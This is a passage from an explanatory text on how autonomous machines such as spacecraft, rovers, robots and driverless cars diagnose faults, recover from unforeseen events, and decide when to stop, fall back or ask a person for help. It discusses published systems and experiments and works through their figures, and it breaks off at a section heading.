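Livingstone could diagnose a faulty sensor because its model treated sensors as components that can fail. The model contained 12 power switches, a position sensor for each and three current sensors. Suppose the software turns a device off and the position sensor still reads "on", but the current sensor detects no current. A broken position sensor explains this with one fault. If the switch were stuck, the current sensor would have to be broken as well. If each fault has a probability of 1 per cent, the first explanation is about 100 times as likely as the second.

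The stuck thruster was harder to diagnose. Livingstone could infer from the error in the spacecraft's orientation and the direction in which each thruster pushes that one of two valves was stuck closed, but not which one. It did not need to identify the valve, because the different mode of attitude control it recommended would compensate for the fault in either case, much as opening valve B helps under both diagnoses.

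Remote Agent ran for 29 hours from 17 May and for another six hours on 21 May. It met all its formal objectives, although a deadlock in its own code cut the first run short.

### How much four simulated failures prove

The flight was good evidence that diagnosis, planning and execution can work together on a real spacecraft's computer, but much weaker evidence that Remote Agent could deal with real faults. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that every failure in the scenarios was simulated. The engineers fed the software false readings consistent with the failure they had chosen. Such readings are relatively easy to diagnose because the engineers design them to match a failed mode in the model. A real fault may come and go, produce readings that fit no mode well, or damage several devices at once.

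The repairs did not have to overcome physical damage either. The thruster that Remote Agent worked around was healthy. The software never sent the commands to the camera's power switch, because the project team was worried about how switching the camera off would affect temperature.

Four successes are also weak evidence that the program is reliable. A program that handled such faults only 47 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing four independent tests. Even that calculation assumes that the four failures were a random sample of those a spacecraft might suffer, but the team chose them in advance.

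The second run included one unstaged problem, when a message about the ion engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues consider that the software was right to stop the engine's start-up sequence, but its estimate of the engine's state no longer matched reality, though this did no harm. The team had known that lost messages were a weakness but had decided that a remedy was outside the scope of the experiment.

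Ground tests add some support. After each major software release, the team tested the diagnostic part in 110 of the most likely failure situations. Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports in two years, of which 85 concerned diagnosis and repair and 233 concerned the planner. Bernard and colleagues call the diagnostic part the most stable of the three, which they attribute to the maturity of the technology and a task that hardly changed during the project.

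### Later flights

According to Balaban and colleagues, Livingstone's successor, Livingstone 2, became the diagnostic part of several prototypes, but few practical systems followed. Engineers continued to use prepared responses on later spacecraft such as the Curiosity rover.

*Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, by Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues, describes a later, related system that NASA test-flew on a drone with eight rotors. Its diagnostic program uses a table that lists, for each test, the faults that could make it fail. A failed test marks all of those faults as possible causes, and a passed test rules them out. If several possible causes remain, the software can choose a procedure to distinguish them, which Livingstone's one-step search for repairs did not do.

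The software then looks for a new flight plan that is safe despite the remaining faults and disrupts the mission as little as possible. If the laser altimeter is unreliable, for instance, the drone must stay farther from the ground. As on Deep Space 1, the researchers introduced the faults on purpose, so the flight mainly tested whether the parts worked together.

### When a repair interferes with the mission

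Deep Space 1 also shows why a repair program can't always work in isolation. The mechanism that swivelled the spacecraft's engine nozzle and the one that turned its solar panels depended on the same electronics board. Resetting the board could restore communication with the engine's mechanism, but it also interrupted control of the solar panels. The reset was harmless at some times but could ruin an activity at others, so the executive had to check what else was happening before ordering it.

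Balaban and colleagues want to deal with such conflicts at the root. In the usual design, one program detects faults, diagnoses them, perhaps predicts how long the damaged part will last, and recommends a repair, while a different program plans the mission. They make three claims about this arrangement:

- Predicting when a component will fail is not meaningful if the machine's own actions affect its wear, and is useful only under certain conditions if they do not.
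- Health management and decision making should use one common model.
- Emergency responses should stay separate from that model.

The paper supports the claim about prediction with a simple example. A component starts with a health of 1 and fails when its health reaches 0. One model assumes that the component loses 0.05 per time step and predicts failure after 20 steps. A second model assumes that each step has a 0.2 probability of a 0.10 loss instead. The average loss is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06 per step, and the expected failure comes after 16.7 steps. The predictions differ by 3.3 steps, but the operators need them to agree within one step.

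The two models agree to within one step once only a quarter of the component's health is left, predicting failure in 5 and 4.2 steps. If a step is one second, the crew has about five seconds, which may be enough to carry out an emergency procedure but not to replace the component. If a step is a year, as it might be for a bridge, the same prediction could be very useful.

Sudden warnings about long-lived parts are also hard to trust. Balaban and colleagues describe an aircraft engine disk that takes months to wear noticeably. If a program predicts during a flight of several hours that the disk will break in about an hour, the crew has little reason to believe it, because the same program gave no warning before take-off.

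If the machine can influence the wear, a prediction also depends on what the machine will do next. The forecast for the lunar rover went wrong at the crater because it assumed that the rover was equally likely to choose any of the later routes. Giving the forecasting program the rover's actual policy would not fully solve the problem, because once the forecast leads to a repair, the rover departs from that policy and the forecast no longer applies.

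### One model for health and mission

In the unified approach, the state includes the condition of the components as well as the rover's position, and the list of actions includes repairs as well as driving. For the rover on the hill, cooling the motor becomes one more action that the planner can schedule. The best achievable value of a state, *U*∗(*s*), then satisfies the Bellman equation:

*U*∗(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *U*∗(*s′*) ]

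The sum covers all possible next states *s′*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give earlier rewards more weight. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the states that action leads to.

At the crater, with one point lost per watt-hour and γ = 1, the software calculates backwards from the goal. Halfway along the right-hand route, the best value is −400 if the ground was difficult and −300 if it was moderate. The software then uses these values to score the right-hand route from the start, and again finds it better than the left. The same equation applies to repairs, so a repair is worthwhile only if it improves the rest of the mission.

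The argument is convincing but limited. The rover examples are short calculations with known probabilities, not tests on a machine, and they compare the unified planner with fairly crude alternatives, such as a health program that bans all uphill driving. A separate program that gave the planner the motor's heating and cooling rates would let it find the same route. Remote Agent did something similar when its executive sent the planner the information that the camera would not switch off. Full unification helps most when there are too many such interactions for designers to decide beforehand what information the programs should exchange.

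Unification also makes the calculation larger. Suppose the mission planner distinguishes 1,000 combinations of position and battery charge, and the health program tracks ten components with three modes each, or 59,049 combinations. The separate models have about 60,000 states in total, but the unified model includes every pair, or about 59 million. Balaban and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would have been difficult for older computers and algorithms, but believe that recent advances make it feasible. Planning only for the current situation also reduces the calculation, though the program must still examine what might happen afterwards.

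One argument for a separate emergency system is that a deliberate search for the best policy may take too long in an emergency. Designers can also guarantee the performance of a simple reaction more easily, and a system built differently from the main one is less likely to fail for the same reason. On Deep Space 1, which had such a system, Remote Agent reacted to slightly smaller deviations than the ordinary fault protection did, so it had the first chance to solve a problem. If Remote Agent took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault.

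### Switching between small models

Another way to limit the calculation is to avoid building the large model. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues do this in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* for a driverless car that meets obstacles on its route. The car's navigation model covers 30 road junctions and assumes that the road is clear. An obstacle model has 40 states, which describe the car's position relative to the obstacle, whether the left and right lanes are free, and whether the obstacle is still in the way. The car has separate versions of this model for parked vehicles, for vehicles that stop and go, such as garbage trucks, and for erratic obstacles, such as animals.

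Svegliato and colleagues' car runs one small model at a time. A single model covering navigation and all three kinds of obstacle would need 30 × 40³ = 1,920,000 states, which they consider too many for the best available planning programs. Navigation is the regular process, and each obstacle model belongs to an exception handler, a program that takes over until it has dealt with the obstacle or given up.

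A supervising program decides which process to run based on its belief about whether there is an obstacle and of what kind. If the belief strongly favours a parked car, the program starts the process that overtakes at once. The process for stop-and-go vehicles overtakes cautiously, and the one for erratic obstacles waits. If the belief is evenly divided, the car can wait or edge forward to gather more information. When a process pauses or ends, it returns a signal, such as "still blocked", which the supervisor uses to update its belief.

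The supervisor uses a summary of each process, without the details of the small models. The summary describes how running the process is likely to change the situation and the exception, its cost, and which signal it will return. The supervisor can therefore treat "run the handler for parked cars" as a single action. It has only 16 states, which combine four waiting times with four possibilities for the obstacle, including none. Together with the navigation model and the three obstacle models, that makes 30 + 120 + 16 = 166 states. A fourth kind of obstacle would add 44 states to this total, but would make the combined model 40 times as large.

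If no handler fits, the car hands control to a person. Svegliato and colleagues measured how much the other handlers reduce this need on a route with twelve obstacles, three of each kind and three that the car did not recognise:

| Available handlers | Handovers to a person | Share of time driving itself | Time for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human help only | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 s |
| Plus parked vehicles | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 s |
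| Plus stop-and-go vehicles | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 s |
| Plus erratic obstacles | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 s |

Without any handlers, the car could not finish, because each of the twelve obstacles would have led to a collision or an endless wait. With human help available, neither happened. Each additional handler removed three handovers and saved about 50 seconds. The researchers also demonstrated the complete system on a real road with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian, but reported no success rates for this test.

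According to a proof sketch, the handlers can deal with their obstacles from any state. The car can always stop to avoid a collision and continue when the road is clear. This holds only within the model, and it assumes that the obstacle eventually stops blocking the road and that the car has recognised it correctly.

The designers had anticipated three of the four kinds of obstacle and written a model for each. The car handed every obstacle of the fourth kind to a person. Svegliato and colleagues call the obstacles unanticipated scenarios, but they are unanticipated only in the sense that the navigation model does not cover them.

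The models are also small because they assume that exceptions occur one at a time, and Svegliato and colleagues leave interacting exceptions to future work. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked car while the handler for parked cars is guiding the vehicle past it. To represent any mixture of three kinds of obstacle, the supervisor would need 8 possibilities instead of 4, and for ten kinds it would need 1,024 instead of 11. Designers would also have to work out what each handler should do when another obstacle is present.

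## How can a machine recover when no model covers what happened?

The driverless car that Svegliato and colleagues tested handed control to a person whenever it met an obstacle it had no handler for. A machine with nobody to call can instead try general-purpose repairs, relearn what its body can do, run tests to find out what is wrong, or draw on general knowledge about the world. How much each option can handle depends on what the designers prepared and on whether the machine can survive a wrong attempt.

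### A small set of general repairs

A robot in the Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest for driverless vehicles, ran into a chain-link fence that its sensors could not detect. Its software had no record of an obstacle, so it kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save the motors. A satellite turned to look at a distant star, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. Its operators had forgotten to include a command to turn back, and it could no longer receive one.

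*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) uses both cases to argue that a machine can notice a problem without understanding it. The robot's software needed only the expectation that turning wheels produce forward movement, and the satellite's needed the expectation of regular contact with Earth. Anderson and colleagues consider it easier to monitor the machine than the world, because a machine has a limited number of performance measures, while the world is too large to model and nobody knows beforehand which parts of it will matter.

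Metacognition is reasoning about one's own reasoning and performance. The metacognitive loop is a program that designers attach to a machine's ordinary software. It notes when an expectation is violated, assesses what kind of problem this might be, and puts a response in place. If the violation continues, it tries a different one.

In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues argue that a few strategies are enough to deal with almost any anomaly. Their examples are trying again, ignoring the problem, making small random changes, confirming the data, checking the equipment, starting to train a new skill, asking for help, giving up, and shutting down.

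Three linked networks of concepts connect an unfamiliar event to one of these strategies. The designers attach concrete expectations, such as a limit on a sensor reading, to the edge of the first network. When an expectation fails, the software activates more abstract concepts, such as "reward not received". These concepts link to general classes of failure in the second network, and the likely classes link to types of response in the third. The designers specify what each type of response means for their machine. The network of failures is necessary because one sign can have several causes, and some causes can be identified only when several signs occur together.

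The software in Cox and Perlis's *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* treats each concept as a variable that is either true or false. It calculates the probability of each class of failure from the signs it has observed, then chooses the response with the highest expected utility, taking costs into account.

Suppose the robot at the fence starts with a probability of 0.7 that something is blocking it and 0.3 that its position sensor is wrong. Recovery earns 10 points. Backing up and turning loses 2 points and frees a blocked robot 60 per cent of the time. Resetting the sensor loses 1 point and fixes a faulty sensor 80 per cent of the time. Backing up has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 2.2, and resetting has 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 1.4, so the robot backs up first. If that fails, the probability of an obstacle drops to 0.28/0.58, or 0.48. Backing up again now has an expected utility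 of 0.9, and resetting has 3.1, so the robot resets its sensor.

The robot doesn't have to represent a fence, only the class "something is blocking the robot". Haidarian and colleagues say that such classes form a finite core of modest size, general enough for nearly every anomaly. But the broader a class is, the less it helps the robot choose what to do. The possible responses include asking for help and giving up, so having a response to every anomaly doesn't mean the robot can recover from every one. The researchers deny that the loop is a "magic-bullet intelligence" and consider it an improvement if a stuck robot merely stops spinning its wheels.

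The loop also depends on expectations, and the designers supply the first ones. If the lunar rover with the dragging brake found its battery lower than expected halfway round the detour, the loop would count this as evidence against the chosen response and trigger a review of the options. The rover could detect that something was still wrong, though it would not identify the brake as the cause.

### Testing the loop on sudden changes

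Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on a program that learned to collect rewards on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Two opposite corners held rewards. The program used Q-learning, a method that stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every state *s* and corrects it after each move:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) is the value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each experience moved the stored value halfway towards the new estimate. The discount factor γ of 0.9 made later rewards count for less. The program usually chose the action with the highest value, but 5 per cent of the time it moved at random to keep exploring.

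After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards and let the program continue for another 10,000. They tried 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each. Q-learning can adapt to a change by itself, but slowly. If the reward in a corner changes from 10 to −10, the program soon learns to avoid the last step into that corner, but the values of squares farther away still lead it towards the corner. A penalty that becomes a reward is even harder to discover, because the program has learned to stay away from it.

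The researchers compared the standard program with several versions that reacted to violated expectations. They measured performance as the average reward per move divided by the highest possible average. Two versions responded by exploring more, one at a constant rate and the other at a rate that fell steadily back to normal.

| Version | Reaction after three violations | All moves after the change | Last 2,000 moves |
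|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple loop | Discards its policy and starts again | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive loop | Does the same, but also monitors delays and average reward | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Constant exploration | Moves at random 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Declining exploration | Starts at 80% random moves and returns to 5% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
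| Sophisticated loop | Starts again or explores more, depending on severity | 0.567 | Not reported |

The sophisticated loop did about 7 per cent better than the standard program on average, but results differed widely between mild and severe changes. Discarding the policy and starting again helped greatly when the rewards changed drastically, but it did harm when they barely changed, because the old policy was still good. Constant exploration lost the most reward at first but had the best policy at the end.

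According to Anderson and colleagues, the loop improves performance if *D* × *V* > *F* × *I*, leaving aside the computing it needs. Here *D* is the number of real changes it detects, *V* is the average gain from responding to one, *F* is the number of false alarms and *I* is the average loss from responding to one. If a timely response gains 2,000 points and an unnecessary one loses 500, more than one alarm in five must be real for the loop to help. If only 1 per cent of alarms were real, as in the earlier example of rare faults, the loop would make performance worse.

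The test shows that a program can respond usefully without knowing which change to expect. However, only the rewards changed, while the squares and possible moves stayed the same. The researchers also refined the loop after seeing how earlier versions handled the same 22 changes, so its score may be better than it would be on new ones. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) extends the idea to the learning process. The software monitors whether its learning is stable, and regulates when it may continue to learn and how it restores trust in that learning after a period of instability.

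### Relearning a damaged body

Starting again is slow on a physical machine, because learning to walk by unguided trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that reduced this number by learning a model of its own body. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but its software had no description of how the parts fitted together.

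The robot first made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then generated 15 candidate models of the body that might explain the reading and searched for the movement for which their predictions differed most. If some models predict a tilt of 5 degrees and others 20, for example, one reading can count against many of them. After 16 such movements, the software used the best model to develop a way of walking in simulation.

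Across 30 experiments, this method found the correct arrangement of parts 13 times, while two versions that used random movements found it 7 and 8 times. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The robot tested itself again, and its estimates of the remaining length were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions. With a revised model, it developed a new gait and moved forward again.

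Nobody had told the software which leg was damaged, but the researchers had limited the kinds of damage it could represent. After the damage, it kept the old arrangement of parts in its models and could change only the sizes of the limbs. Its candidate models could therefore describe a shortened leg, but could not correctly describe a jammed joint or a loose battery.

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), the robot keeps its original model and learns which movements that work in simulation also work on its damaged body. This is easier than learning a new model of the body. The paper compares the robot to a patient who can usually predict whether a movement will hurt but needs a doctor to find the cause of the pain.

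A year later, *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) presented a method that prepares thousands of alternative behaviours before any damage occurs. The researchers tested it on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. A gait for this robot has 36 adjustable numbers, too many to search after damage, so they described each gait by only six numbers, the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. Each of the six could take five values, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. A program simulated millions of movements of the undamaged robot and stored the fastest gait it found for each type. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

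When the robot's performance drops, its software picks a promising gait from the map and the robot tries it. A camera measures the robot's speed, and the software corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. For example, if a gait that relies on the left middle leg fails, the predicted speeds of other gaits that rely on that leg also fall. The software chooses the next gait by weighing both its predicted speed and the uncertainty of that prediction, so the robot soon tries a different type of gait.

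The search ends when a tested gait exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map. If a gait reaches 0.21 metres per second and the highest remaining prediction is 0.22, the threshold is 0.198, so the robot keeps that gait. Failed trials lower the predictions, so a slow gait can also end the search. The chosen gait is therefore good compared with the alternatives, but judging whether it is good enough for the task requires a separate standard.

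Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of the method under six conditions and compared the results with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. The table gives speeds in metres per second, and those for the new gaits are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
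| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 attempts, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges of 24 to 134 seconds and 3 to 16 attempts. Another 80 runs with a different description of the gaits gave similar results. Another experiment used a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, the arm usually recovered in under 30 seconds and fewer than 10 attempts.

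This is strong evidence that a robot can recover from damage that nobody listed. The researchers had to provide a simulator of the intact robot, a useful way to describe gaits and a measure of success, but they did not have to simulate a missing leg or write a procedure for one. When they searched the 36 original numbers without the map, they found no gait that worked.

The robot can recover only if at least one gait stored in advance still works on the damaged body and the robot can measure its own speed. If the camera were faulty, the software could reject good gaits and keep bad ones.

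### Design principles for the unexpected

A new gait does not help a robot whose path is blocked by an object it cannot identify. Marron and colleagues propose that such a robot probe the object. In their example, a delivery vehicle in a factory yard finds an unknown object blocking a narrow route. It could compare its camera pictures with images on the internet and push the object gently. If the object is an empty cardboard box, the vehicle can move it aside. Otherwise, it can look for a way round or call for help.

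Preparing a vehicle to probe an object is different from giving it a list of possible objects. The vehicle may need an arm or extra sensors that its normal deliveries do not require, or access to the factory's security cameras. Its software must also be able to use this equipment for purposes nobody planned. Marron and colleagues therefore want designers to describe a machine's sensors and movements in a form that any of its programs can use, instead of reserving them for particular tasks.

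They add several other principles:

- The machine should examine its own state and history. A fly that keeps hitting a window lacks this ability. The software should recognise that it has been in the same state before or that an action has not worked.
- It should look ahead, for example by simulating whether its battery will last or by using a high camera to see farther down the road.
- Designers should give it responsibilities as well as goals. A driverless taxi that is responsible for its passenger's safety would arrange another means of transport if it broke down, even if its goal was only to drive to an address.
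- It should imitate others when appropriate. If one lane is empty and the other holds a long queue, the empty lane is probably blocked.

The principles are plausible, but Marron and colleagues call their list preliminary and report no tests of it. They compiled it from discussions with scientists and professionals and extended it after a workshop for students. Some of the principles can also mislead a machine. The cars in the queue might be waiting for a car park, and a taxi that joined them would be stuck for no reason, so the software needs some way to check its interpretation.

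### A robot that tests its hypotheses

In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz present software they built to make such checks. It runs on a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, a camera on its head and a laser scanner in its base. When something goes wrong, the robot makes movements only to distinguish between possible causes.

The software uses a graph with 34 nodes. Eight are checks, such as whether the camera can see the gripper or whether the measured speed matches the command. Sixteen represent parts of the robot and its software, and ten represent problems, such as a broken arm or a covered camera. Arrows show which parts each check gives evidence about and which parts each problem would affect.

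If a check fails, the software lists every problem that could explain the failure and looks for a test to narrow the list. It discards any test that involves all the possible causes, because the result couldn't distinguish between them, and favors one that involves about half. If ten causes were equally likely and an ideal test were always available, each result would rule out about half of the remaining causes, so four tests would be enough. Once the software has chosen a test, a planning program works out how to move the robot into position for it.

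In one demonstration, the researchers covered the camera. The robot appeared to have obstacles on every side and stopped making progress, although its wheels worked normally. It raised its gripper in front of the camera, but the camera didn't detect it. Either the camera or the arm could be at fault, so the robot next held the gripper in front of the laser scanner. The scanner detected it, which ruled out a fault in the arm.

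No further test could distinguish a covered camera from a broken one. The robot had an action for removing a cover but none for repairing a camera, so it swept its arm across its face. This cleared the view, and the robot completed its journey. Livingstone, by comparison, could choose a repair that suited several diagnoses but could not plan a test to tell them apart.

Thierauf and Scheutz demonstrated the same graph in three other cases. When the laser scanner was at fault, the robot ignored its data and drove more slowly. When the researchers disabled the head sensor and slowed one wheel, the robot ignored the sensor and corrected its steering. When they pressed the emergency stop, every test that needed movement failed, and the robot called for a human operator.

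These demonstrations show that one graph can serve for several faults, even two at once. Thierauf and Scheutz report no success rates, so it is unclear how often the method works. The demonstrations also leave out intermittent faults, which could let a defective part pass a test.

Thierauf and Scheutz state that the robot can find solutions in situations it has never experienced. This is true of new combinations, since nobody wrote the sequence of tests in advance. But people supplied most of the graph by hand, along with the ten problems and the actions that solve them. Thierauf and Scheutz acknowledge that they have to assume the failure states and their remedies are already known, and they regard classifying new kinds of failure as an open problem. If an eleventh problem occurred, a check might still fail, but the software would search for the cause among the ten it had.

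### Language models as a source of explanations

To recognise a problem that its model does not cover, a machine needs knowledge from outside that model. Marron and colleagues want machines to have general knowledge of the world, such as that a box on the floor will not start moving by itself but a person might. They suggest storing it on the machine or providing it from a server. Language models are a newer possible source, because their training text covers many more subjects than designers could enter by hand.

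The machine's software could describe the situation in words to a language model, list the available sensors and actions, and request possible causes and tests. For the lunar rover, the software would report the high energy use and list the rover's parts. Texts about vehicles often mention brakes that fail to release, so the language model might suggest this cause and recommend comparing the wheels' temperatures. The rover could then consider an explanation that its own model does not contain.

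This would help with events that no model covers, where the other methods are weakest. But a plausible explanation can be wrong, as difficult ground was for the rover's energy use. A suggestion becomes useful when the machine can test it, and a rover without thermometers on its wheels would need a different test. The software that requests the advice must also include the relevant facts in its request. If it describes the problem only as "difficult ground", the language model's answer may not mention the brakes.

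There is still little evidence from physical robots. In the small 2026 comparison described at the beginning, a language-model agent succeeded only when it had a document about its particular robot. This suggests that an agent needs a description of the machine's body as well as general knowledge, but the comparison tested an ordinary task, not recovery from a fault.

Large robot policies that accept instructions in words have a similar limitation. Gu and colleagues reported that these policies fail much more often at new tasks than at those they were trained on. Broad training reduces the number of completely new situations, but it does not ensure a correct response to those that remain.

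In self-adaptive software, a language model could help with the planning step of the MAPE-K loop when no stored policy fits an event. The software managing a web server could often test the proposed change on a copy of the system first, but a rover has no copy of itself to test on. Whether a language model can judge the quality of its own advice is a separate problem.

### When a wrong trial cannot be undone

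In most of these methods, the machine learns from its failed attempts, so it has to survive them. Haidarian and colleagues describe a program that played Bolo, a tank computer game. The program had no plan for hostile pillboxes, armed positions that fire on tanks, and it lost its tank at the first encounter. Its metacognitive loop compared this defeat with earlier successes and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. The loop had no record of any action that damages armour, so it ranked the program's actions by how likely they were to help and tried them until it discovered that shooting worked.

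The program solved a problem its designers had left out of its plans, but it had to lose a tank first. A lost tank is easy to replace in a game, but Anderson and colleagues warn that random exploration can be disastrous in some environments, and mention that NASA discourages improvisation for this reason.

Even a small risk in each trial adds up. Suppose every attempt to find a new gait has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the robot. Over the 8 attempts that Cully and colleagues' robot typically needed, the total risk is 15 per cent, and over 16 attempts it is 28 per cent. A fall that may do little damage on a laboratory floor could end a mission at the edge of a crater.

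Designers can reduce the risk by adding a penalty for danger to the rule the machine uses to choose its trials. Cully and colleagues' search balances speed against uncertainty, and Thierauf and Scheutz's software looks for tests that divide the suspected causes evenly. Neither rule, as they describe it, includes a separate penalty for danger. With one, a robot might move one leg while the others support it before it tries a fast gait, or look at an object from several sides before pushing it. It would probably learn less from each trial and need more of them.

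The machine could also compare the value of the whole search with that of not searching. Suppose a damaged rover would earn 100 points if it could drive again, and 20 if it stayed put and used its instruments. If it needs 8 trials to find a way to drive, and each has a 2 per cent chance of destroying it, the search is worth 0.98⁸ × 100 = 85 points, so the rover should try. If the risk is 20 per cent per trial, the search is worth only 17 points, and the rover should stay put. The software needs an estimate of this risk, but its simulator describes the rover before the damage.

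## When should a machine stop, fall back or ask for help?

A damaged rover can fall back to staying where it is and using its instruments. A fallback needs little or no diagnosis, so it can handle faults that nobody foresaw. But a machine that stops is not doing its task and may be in the way. A machine can instead ask a person for help if someone is free to answer and there is time to wait.

### Safe modes and restarts

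A spacecraft needs power, a tolerable temperature and contact with Earth, whatever has gone wrong. In a typical safe mode, the software switches off the instruments and other nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna at Earth and waits for commands. This gives engineers time to look for the cause of the fault.

A machine can also trigger a fallback without diagnosing the fault. Many spacecraft have a timer that restarts with every command they receive. If it runs out, the software treats contact as lost and begins a prepared sequence, such as switching to another receiver or turning the craft. The same sequence can deal with a broken receiver or a badly pointed antenna. Such a timer could have saved the satellite whose operators forgot the command to turn back towards Earth.

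Restarting a component is a similar fallback for software. It returns the program to a starting state that has worked before. This clears the error but leaves the fault that caused it, so the program will fail again if the same conditions return. Designers therefore usually limit how many times the machine can restart a component before it tries a stronger response.

Restarting the smallest part first often makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restarting one program takes 2 seconds and restarting the whole computer takes 60. If the small restart works in 70 per cent of cases, trying it first takes 2 + 0.3 × 60 = 20 seconds on average. Trying it first saves time on average as long as the small restart works more than once in 30 attempts. But a restart can erase useful information. If a car restarts the program that tracks pedestrians, it may lose its record of a person who was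 beside it two seconds earlier.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can prove that a short braking program will stop a car within a certain distance, given working brakes and a known road surface, but they can prove much less about a neural network that steers through city traffic. A machine with the Simplex design has both kinds of controller. The complex one normally drives, while a small switching program keeps checking whether the simple, verified one could still keep the machine safe. The program switches to the simple controller while it still can.

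Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car is driving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. The switching program checks the distance ten times a second, and between two checks the complex controller might accelerate the car by 0.2 metres per second. By the next check, the car would have travelled another 1.5 metres and would need 23.1 metres to stop. The switching program must therefore hand over control when the obstacle is still 24.6 metres away.

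The switching program can respond without diagnosing why the complex controller has failed to brake. The cause could be a bug, a damaged processor or an image unlike anything in the training data. This makes Simplex useful in unanticipated situations and is consistent with Balaban and colleagues' argument for keeping emergency responses separate.

However, the proof applies only if the distance measurement is correct and the car is safe once it is stationary. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead, neither controller can stop in time.

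### Stopping a driverless car

The driverless car's counterpart to safe mode is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the car tries to reach when it should not continue its trip. The term comes from definitions by SAE, an engineering society. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk in this state need not be minimal, because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

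The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE to set a minimum standard for such a stop. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

A car that can still steer has better options than one that can only brake. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis, therefore ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability they left. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent that lists five "degraded states":

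| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Malfunction that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main self-driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as intersections |
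| 5 | Total loss of the main self-driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

To choose a response, the car only has to judge what it can still do. But the ranking covers malfunctions of the car itself, so it doesn't include a response for a fully working car that can't interpret its surroundings.

### Comparing the costs

In that situation, the car can act on its best guess, ask a remote helper or stop. Designers can compare the expected cost of each option:

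- Acting costs *pH*, where *p* is the probability that the action causes harm and *H* is the size of the harm.
- Asking costs *wt* + *qH*, where *t* is the waiting time in minutes, *w* is the cost of each minute and *q* is the probability of harm after the helper has answered.
- Stopping costs *S*, which includes the abandoned trip, the recovery of the car and any danger or delay it causes where it stands.

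Asking is better than acting if the wait is shorter than (*p* − *q*)*H*/*w*.

Suppose a car reaches an intersection where the traffic lights have gone out, again with invented numbers. Crossing without advice causes harm once in 1,000 attempts, and crossing with advice does so once in 10,000. The harm counts as 10,000 penalty points, each minute of waiting as 1 and giving up the trip as 60. The expected penalty for crossing without advice is then 10 points. The expected penalty for asking is 2 points if the answer takes one minute, so the car should ask. If the answer takes 20 minutes, the penalty for asking rises to 21 points, and the car should cross without advice. The two options are equal when the answer takes nine minutes.

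The harm from stopping varies even more, because it depends on where the machine stops. A car stopped in a parking bay harms nobody. One stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station may be more dangerous than one that drives on slowly, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

Much of the harm from stopping falls on people who don't own the machine. If a company counts only the lost fare and the recovery truck, its cars will stop more often than they should. Smith argues that emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin effectively subsidise driverless cars by dealing with the problems the cars cause.

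The comparison also depends on the car's own estimate of *p*. If the car has misinterpreted the situation, it may rate a very dangerous action as safe.

### The car that moved too soon

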